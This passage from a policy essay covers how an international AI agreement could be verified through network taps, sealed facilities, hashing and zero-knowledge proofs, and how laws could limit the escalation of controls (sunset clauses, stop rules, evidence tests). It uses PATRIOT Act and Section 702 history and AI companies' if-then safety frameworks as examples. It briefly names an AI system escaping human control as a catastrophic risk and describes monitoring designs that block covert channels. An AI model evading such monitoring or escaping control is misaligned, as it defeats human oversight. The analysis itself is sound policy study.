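The device would also rewrite the technical labels on each message and even out the timing, because a company could hide a code in either. The tap wouldn't stop a secret job from running inside the building, but it would make it hard to get the results out. Undeclared buildings would need a different kind of search.

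The inspector could learn a lot from very few records. If one record in 10,000 comes from forbidden work, a random sample of 30,000 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one such record (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If the data centre handles a billion records a day, the sealed facility would open only 0.003 percent of them.

But the company can't know which records the inspector will choose, so it has to keep all billion. Cankaya and colleagues assume that the company would store everything the device hashes for as long as the agreement requires. A system that shows the inspector almost nothing would therefore rule out zero data retention. Inspectors could reduce this conflict by choosing each day's sample the next morning and letting the company delete the rest, but then they couldn't check the deleted records if a suspicion arose later.

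*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, by Cankaya and colleagues, estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, and that tapping a data centre's links to the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the cost of the site. Tapping the much heavier traffic inside would have to start gradually. The other half of the system, which replays the sampled work, is less developed. IFP recommends prizes, test sites and the construction of a fully verifiable data centre, which suggests that none exists yet.

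Zero-knowledge proofs would in theory remove the need to store the text. They are a mathematical method of proving a statement without revealing anything else, so a company could show that an answer came from a declared model while keeping the question, the answer and the model secret. If it could prove every answer as it was produced, it could delete the text at once. For large models, however, the proof takes far more computation than the answer. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* recommends sealed facilities first, and proofs only "if and when they mature". Even then, proofs would cover only samples from stored records, to keep costs down.

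Proving someone's age takes far less computation. A bank or government office checks the person's documents once and puts a signed token on their phone. A website can then check the signature and learn only that the visitor is an adult. If the phone showed every site the same token, the sites could compare records and track the visitor, so better systems use each token once or send a zero-knowledge proof that the phone holds a valid one. In July 2025 the European Commission published a design for an app of this kind, and five countries agreed to test it. The same month, Google released free software for the zero-knowledge version.

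A token that reveals only an age makes it hard to notice when an older brother has lent his phone. The website could demand a face scan each time, but then it would collect more personal data than before. Designers have to choose how many underage users they will accept getting through in return for privacy, and a government that treats every borrowed phone as a failure will push them towards the scan.

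### Safeguards that can be unplugged

The critic in *Is it Actually a Deal?* calls Plan A's privacy promises "a completely detachable part of the plan". If a government dropped the promise of zero retention, the chip registers, inspections and taps would continue as before. No equipment would have to change, so customers might never find out.

Alexander has a similar worry about the duty to publish research. The plan pairs that duty with the ban on open-weight models, so that companies in several countries could build AI of similar quality and none could dominate. He concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban without the duty. One of the plan's authors, answering a commenter on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, wrote that full research transparency is "NOT a load bearing part of Plan A". This weakens the main reply to Krier, which depends on transparency to explain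 how the taps would spread power.

Other safeguards would be much harder to drop, because the control couldn't run without them. Neither Beijing nor Washington would let the other's inspectors read its companies' data. A tap that sent readable text abroad would therefore end the agreement, and the company would see it on its side of the splitter. This safeguard protects someone who can check it and leave the agreement, but the people who type the prompts can do neither. Sealed facilities and hashes could fully protect both governments' secrets while the company stored every conversation and its own government read them.

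To protect users too, a design has to make the control depend on their privacy. Age tokens come fairly close, because the website never receives a name. Officials who later wanted a list of its visitors would have to replace the system, and visitors would notice the site asking who they were. Volokh's suggestion that a city buy cameras incompatible with face recognition works in the same way, by making it expensive again to add face recognition later.

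A company can still remove a built-in safeguard, as Apple did when it withdrew its encrypted iCloud setting in Britain. But Apple had to do so publicly, whereas a company that had only promised not to look at its customers' data could have complied with the Home Office's order without anyone noticing.

One commenter on *Is it Actually a Deal?* suggested that ordinary users might gain privacy by sharing AI services with governments. European governments would want to use these services for state secrets, so they would audit one another to make sure that nobody could read the traffic. The critic doubted that governments would extend such protection to foreign citizens and put more faith in start-ups. Under the commenter's idea, the privacy rules would at least be defended by governments that could stop using the services.

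This protection lasts only as long as the agreement does, and Plan A's supporters don't expect the agreement to be permanent. Alexander notes that the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If Plan A collapsed, the foreign inspectors would leave, and the strongest reason for sending only hashes would disappear. Each government would keep the taps, stored prompts and chip register on its own territory. Vipra makes a similar prediction about controls built into chips. She expects them to fail because other countries will learn to make their own chips, but the ability to watch people who still use the monitored chips would remain.

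## Legal limits on escalation: stop rules, expiry dates and evidence tests

If the agreement behind Plan A collapsed, a government could keep its taps and chip registers running unless a law required it to switch them off. Legislators could write that requirement into the law at the start. They have several legal tools for this, each acting on a different part of the loop that leads from a leak to a stricter rule. Some have been used for decades, while others are mostly proposals.

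### Stating how much evasion to expect

If a government never says what a control is for, any evasion looks like failure. Legislators could state that a control is meant to delay a technology's spread or make it more expensive, and say how much evasion they expect. A news report of evasion would then not be enough to show that the policy had failed.

Britain does something similar with inflation. The government sets the Bank of England a target of 2 percent, and the Bank's governor must write an open letter of explanation whenever inflation is more than a point above or below it. Missing the target does not give the Bank new powers. American officials could announce that smuggled chips should supply less than a tenth of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimated the share at about a third at the end of 2025, so this target would call for tighter enforcement now, but everyone would know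 to stop tightening once the share fell below a tenth.

Few ministers would want to announce an acceptable number of children who see pornography, though. When Britain decided against age checks for VPNs, it promised to act if evasion became significant but gave no figure. A target also needs something to measure, which anti-money-laundering rules have never had.

### Limits that move and rules that stop

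Legislators can tie a numerical limit to a formula so that it doesn't tighten or loosen by accident. In the United States, a 2002 law indexed the limit on individual donations to a candidate to inflation, and the limit has since risen from $2,000 per election to $3,500 for 2026 without another vote. Congress did not index the $5,000 limit on donations by political action committees, which has not changed since the 1970s. The threshold for reporting cash transactions isn't indexed either, so it now covers the cash sale of a used car.

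A formula that adjusted the threshold for AI training would have to lower it, so the law would cover smaller developers every year without a new vote. Legislators would also have to choose an index. After five years, the threshold would be about 200 times lower under the fastest efficiency gains that Epoch AI thinks plausible than under the slowest.

A falling threshold therefore needs a stop rule that ends the control once the threshold reaches the controllability floor, so that the government does not keep trying to restrict a technology anyone can get. American export law once contained a similar rule. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, the Commerce Department could drop a licence requirement if the countries it was aimed at could easily buy an equivalent product elsewhere. In 1989 the department used this power to lift the licence requirement for exporting ordinary desktop computers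 to the Soviet bloc, over the objections of Defense Secretary Dick Cheney.

The rule had a large exception, which let the president keep a control on national security grounds. Somebody also had to judge what foreigners could buy, and exporters and defence officials had opposite interests in the answer. But the rule gave exporters a question of fact to argue about. The 1997 law on computer exports had no such rule, so its procedure continued long after the machines it covered had become ordinary.

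### Expiry dates and the surveillance laws

A sunset clause makes reversal easier by changing what happens if legislators do nothing. Repealing an ordinary American law takes a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. An expiring law ends unless both chambers renew it, and 41 of the 100 senators can usually block a bill.

Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, calls this a "presumption exchange" and illustrates it with Congress's 2002 authorisation of the war in Iraq, which had no expiry date. In 2020 the Senate voted 55 to 45, and the House 227 to 186, to stop the president using it against Iran. President Trump vetoed the measure. Lauenroth argues that if the authorisation had been due to expire, the same votes would have forced him to accept the restriction or lose the whole law. This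 assumes that members would have voted the same way with the whole authorisation at stake, which is doubtful.

The best-documented test of expiry dates is the set of powers that Congress created after the attacks of September 11, 2001. *PATRIOT Act Sunsets* (2004), by the digital rights group CDT, counted more than 150 provisions in the USA PATRIOT Act, only 16 of which had an expiry date. Congress made 14 of those permanent in 2006. The remaining two were Section 206, which allowed wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone, and Section 215, which let investigators demand "any tangible thing" relevant to an intelligence or terrorism investigation. A "lone wolf" power from 2004, for foreign terrorists with no known link to a group, expired at the same time as these two.

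Congress extended these powers at least eight times, once by only five weeks, according to dates in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021). The Justice Department had never used the lone wolf power by September 2009, but Congress kept renewing it. The repeated deadlines also took up a lot of time. According to Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?*, House members voted on extensions seven times in 2011.

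In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was using Section 215 of the Patriot Act to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the law did not allow this, and the powers expired on 1 June. The next day Congress restored them in a law that required investigators to name a specific person, account or device. The expiry date forced Congress to decide, but the leak and the court ruling gave members a reason to choose a narrower law.

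The powers expired again in March 2020, when the House and the Senate could not agree on a bill. Congressional Record's *USA FREEDOM Reauthorization Act of 2020* (2020) records Senator Mitch McConnell's warning the next day that important tools would "remain offline". Section 215 reverted to its October 2001 wording, which covered only four kinds of business record. Investigators could still use the lapsed powers in cases already under way. A year later, Congress had not restored them.

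The 2020 lapse counts as a real reversal, although the phone-records programme had already lost much of its value. In 2018 the NSA deleted three years of records because phone companies had sent it data it had no authority to receive.

### Section 702 after its expiry

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a larger power, lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. The agencies had nearly 350,000 targets in 2025. They also collect messages between those targets and Americans, which the FBI can search without a warrant.

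Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012 without major changes and in January 2018 with more privacy protections. The 2024 renewal, which came minutes after the deadline, wrote the FBI's internal approval rules for searches into law but also widened the range of companies that the government could order to help. An amendment to require a warrant failed in the House, 212 to 212. An expiry date can therefore lead to a stricter control as well as a looser one, because people who want more power can also add it to a bill that has to pass.

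Section 702 was next due to expire on 20 April 2026. Republican leaders in the House planned to extend it for 18 months (Holland & Knight, 2026), but Congress moved the date first to 30 April and then to 12 June. The House failed to pass an extension on 11 June (EPIC, *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*, 2026), and the law lapsed the next day, for the first time since 2008.

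Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) attributes the lapse of Section 702 to Trump's attempt to tie its renewal to a voting bill that he could not pass. Nobody had concluded that the power was useless, and the government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, according to Michigan Public (2026).

The surveillance continued despite the lapse because a court had approved a year of collection in March, and the law keeps such approvals in force until they expire. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant rule, notes that Yahoo tested a similar clause in 2008 by refusing to cooperate during a gap between two laws, and the court ordered it to comply. The Cato Institute (2026) adds that most of the NSA's overseas collection runs under an executive order, which a lapse does not affect.

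Two senior Republican senators also asked the administration to draft another order to fill the gap if necessary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Without a new law, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target after March 2027.

Supporters want to restore Section 702 through the annual defence bill, which senators also chose for the chip-tracking measures. More than 25 civil society groups objected in November that this would avoid a proper debate and vote. By 18 November negotiators had not settled the question, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

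### How often sunsets end anything

The largest count of closures under expiry dates comes from American state governments. In 1976 Colorado passed the first law under which agencies would close on a set date unless legislators renewed them, and 35 other states followed. Daniels (1994), in *Termination, Innovation and the American States*, cites surveys that found 271 closures by 1982 and more than 325 by January 1989. If the surveys counted in the same way, closures fell from about 45 a year to about eight, probably because legislators had dealt with the easy cases. Florida closed 90 agencies and created 104. Daniels does not report the number of agencies reviewed in either survey, so the share that survived is unknown.

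A 2001 survey in Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006) found that 32 of the 45 states that replied had tried sunset reviews and that half of those had stopped. South Carolina ended its programme in 1998 because the reviews cost far more than they saved.

More recent research is more favourable to sunset laws. Jones and Quandt followed the states from 1963 to 2022 and found the most consistent gains where the expiry date applied to whole agencies, though the gains varied widely between states. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* concludes that dates become "symbolic deadlines" if nobody believes the law will lapse. Britain's renewals of its terrorism laws fit that description. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* notes that four members of the House of Lords spoke in the 2003 debate on renewing indefinite detention for foreign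 terrorist suspects, and that 13 MPs attended a 2006 debate on control orders.

Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, makes the more serious criticism that expiry dates reassure doubtful legislators, so harsh laws pass more easily, and that later reviews then fail to correct those laws. There is some evidence that expiry dates help bills pass. Fagan and Bilgel studied 1,025 bills from the Congress of 2007 to 2009 and found that 13 percent of those with a time limit became law, compared with 5 percent of permanent ones. Some of that gap must come from the kinds of bill that have time limits, such as annual spending bills. Their model, which tries to isolate the effect of the time limit, estimates that it raises a bill's chances of becoming law by about 60 percent.

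That estimate gives a way to judge Berman's argument. If an expiry date makes a law 1.6 times as likely to pass, an opponent comes out ahead in the long run only if more than 1 − 1/1.6, or 37.5 percent, of such laws lapse. Only two of the 16 surveillance powers lapsed, and that took nearly two decades.

*Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) reports an experiment that complicates this. In it, 1,639 American adults read short descriptions of invented bills on drug overdoses or public health insurance. Adding an expiry date did not raise support overall. It made liberals more willing to accept conservative bills, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. The experiment doesn't refute the finding on real bills, because members of the public may not behave like legislators making a deal.

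### Requiring evidence before an extension

Underhill and Ayres suggest a stricter version, a conditional sunset, under which a law lapses unless an evaluation shows that it works. If the evaluation is favourable, the law could continue automatically, which protects a useful control from an unrelated political fight. Alternatively, legislators could still have to vote for it, which gives opponents another chance to remove it.

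Even if the condition had required only that someone had used the power, it would have ended the lone wolf power in 2009, because nobody had. The power's defenders could still have replied that some powers are for emergencies.

Congress tried a weaker form with the 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic rifles and large magazines, which had a ten-year limit and required the attorney general to study its effects. Researchers found the effects hard to measure, partly because people could keep the guns and magazines they already owned. Congress let the ban expire in 2004, and clearer evidence might not have changed many votes.

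A 2025 executive order by President Trump applied the idea to energy regulation. Existing rules would lapse after about a year unless the agency invited public comments on their costs and benefits and then extended them. No extension could last more than five years (Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act* (2025)). A test like this can remove good rules when an agency lacks the staff to defend them. The magazine Resources warned of legal and practical problems if agencies acted without careful analysis.

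The result of an evidence test also depends on who runs it. FATF's assessors, for example, often work in the system they assess. In *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, Manns (2025) proposes giving the job to inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American agencies, and testing that arrangement in a pilot study.

### Data, costs and promises

Limits on reusing data work against Volokh's cost-lowering slope, because data collected for one purpose can't make the next control cheaper if officials aren't allowed to reuse it. The FBI's searches for Americans in Section 702 data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The 2024 law explains only part of the drop, because the FBI had been tightening its own procedures since 2021. Even so, internal rules can apparently cut the reuse of data a great deal while collection continues.

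Lawmakers can change legal limits, so deleting data gives better protection than restricting its use. American law promised that census answers would stay confidential, but Congress suspended that promise in 1942, and the Census Bureau then gave other agencies information that helped them find Japanese Americans.

If the body that asks for a control had to pay part of its cost, it might be less ready to conclude that the problem is too little control. The 1994 US law on wiretapping telephone networks was close to a test of this. It authorised $500 million to adapt existing equipment, and companies did not have to modify equipment installed before 1995 unless the government paid. Companies paid for most newer equipment, and the broadband providers that regulators added in 2005 also had to cover their own costs. This gave the FBI less reason to economise, although the extension to broadband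 may have had more to do with the growth of the internet than with who paid.

A fee can also keep out people who have valid complaints but little money. If Italy charged football leagues for each wrongful block, they would probably check their lists more carefully, but a small film-maker might stop reporting piracy.

Legislators can also rule out the next step when they take the first. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk* suggests a constitutional right as one way to do this. A right to own guns makes confiscation unlikely, so gun owners have less to fear from registration and some may support it. Free speech rights gave encryption code some of this protection in Bernstein's case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* also suggests package deals in which each side wins and loses something, so that neither gains momentum for its next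 demand.

Congress passed such a package in 1986. It loosened several rules on gun sales, banned the sale of new machine guns to civilians, and forbade the federal government to set up a register of guns or their owners. The ban on a register has lasted 40 years. Federal officials hold hundreds of millions of sales records from dealers that have closed, but keep them in a form they can't search by name. The ban has probably lasted largely because the gun lobby is strong, since a later Congress could have repealed it.

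Volokh leaves open whether people can rely on deals that lack constitutional protection, and events in June 2026 give reason to doubt that they can. President Trump's order on AI disclaimed mandatory licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to restrict Fable 5. To be reliable, a promise has to cover the outcome people fear, whichever law officials use to reach it.

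### If-then frameworks at AI companies

Several AI companies have set conditions for tightening their own controls. Under an if-then framework, a company lists dangerous abilities, tests each new model for them and applies predetermined safeguards if the model has one. Because test results trigger the tightening, scandals should play a smaller role. Without a trigger that people trusted, OpenAI changed its reporting criteria within weeks of the Tumbler Ridge killings.

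The frameworks describe tightening in much more detail than loosening. OpenAI's April 2025 version said the company "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar provision. When Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model needed them, and it left open removing them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

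The clause about rivals resembles a stop rule, because a safeguard protects fewer people once anyone can get the same ability elsewhere. But the least careful company triggers it. If several companies adopted the clause, each could lower its safeguards in response to the others, and a promise to stay slightly ahead of the worst company would only slow the decline. Neither company set a date for a safeguard to lapse unless someone showed it was still useful.

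A company can also rewrite its own conditions. In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause development if its safeguards were not ready, arguing that a pause by one developer while others continued could make the world less safe. California's SB 53 doesn't prevent such changes, but it requires a large developer to publish the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

### When failure may come only once

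These devices assume that a government can learn from mistakes. Critics of stop rules answer that some mistakes leave no time to learn. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, or an AI system escaped human control, having just let a law expire or having forbidden further tightening would have done terrible harm.

Evidence tests work poorly for rare catastrophes. Suppose a control cuts the annual chance of a catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent. The chance of no catastrophe in ten years is then about 90 percent (0.99¹⁰), compared with 82 percent without the control. An evaluator who saw no catastrophe in that time would learn almost nothing about whether the control worked.

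A control that stops only one attempt in ten might still be worth having if it prevents a catastrophe. To use invented figures, if the control cost $2 billion a year and the catastrophe would cost $5 trillion, the control would pay for itself by cutting the annual risk by 0.04 percentage points, which is far too little for any evaluation to detect.

Defenders of stop rules can reasonably reply that a stop rule ends only a control that can no longer bind, and that keeping such a control does not make anyone safer. Keeping it may even do harm if it uses up staff and money needed for vaccines or DNA screening. Evaluators don't have to wait for a disaster, because they can count smuggled chips, try to break safeguards and study near misses. Governments can also tighten controls quickly. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks, and the Commerce Department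 restricted Fable 5 three days after its release.

The size of the possible harm does not justify every control, either. By the same arithmetic, a control costing $200 billion a year would have to cut the annual risk by four percentage points to justify its cost, which is impossible if the risk is 2 percent. Each stricter control needs its own estimate of how much risk it would remove.

The reply is weakest on whether a control can still work. GAO found little evidence for the floor officials used for computers in the 1990s, and an official who set the floor for dangerous AI too high would end a useful control early. Restoring a lapsed control quickly may not help either, since nobody can recall a model whose weights were published during the lapse. Section 702 also shows that a power intelligence officials value highly can expire because of an unrelated dispute.

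The transition clause that kept Section 702 running is a partial solution. Such a clause makes a sunset less effective at limiting surveillance, but in a control on catastrophic risks it would give legislators up to a year to correct an accidental lapse. A legislature could combine it with a firm expiry date for the most intrusive parts, such as storing prompts, and a later one for the rest. This would not help if the catastrophe came from a danger that the control had never covered.

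| Device | What it interrupts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stated target with accepted evasion | Treating every leak as a failure | Works for inflation; almost untried for technology controls |
| Limit that moves by formula | Tightening or loosening by accident | Works for some donation limits; would widen AI rules each year |
| Stop rule | Pursuing a technology that is already widespread | Freed desktop computer exports in 1989; the president could override it |
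| Expiry date | The difficulty of repeal | Narrowed phone-records collection in 2015 and ended some powers in 2020; most renewals were routine |
| Evidence test before extension | Renewal out of habit | Rare; of little use for very unlikely disasters |
| Limit on reusing data | The cost-lowering slope | FBI searches fell sharply; Congress suspended census confidentiality in 1942 |
| Costs on the body that asks | Demands that cost their authors nothing | Suggestive history from telephone wiretapping |
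| Promise against the next step | Fear of the first step, and slippage after it | The ban on a federal gun register has held; the June 2026 promise on AI licensing did not prevent restrictions by another route |
| If-then framework | Tightening after a scandal | Clear on tightening, thin on loosening; companies can rewrite it |
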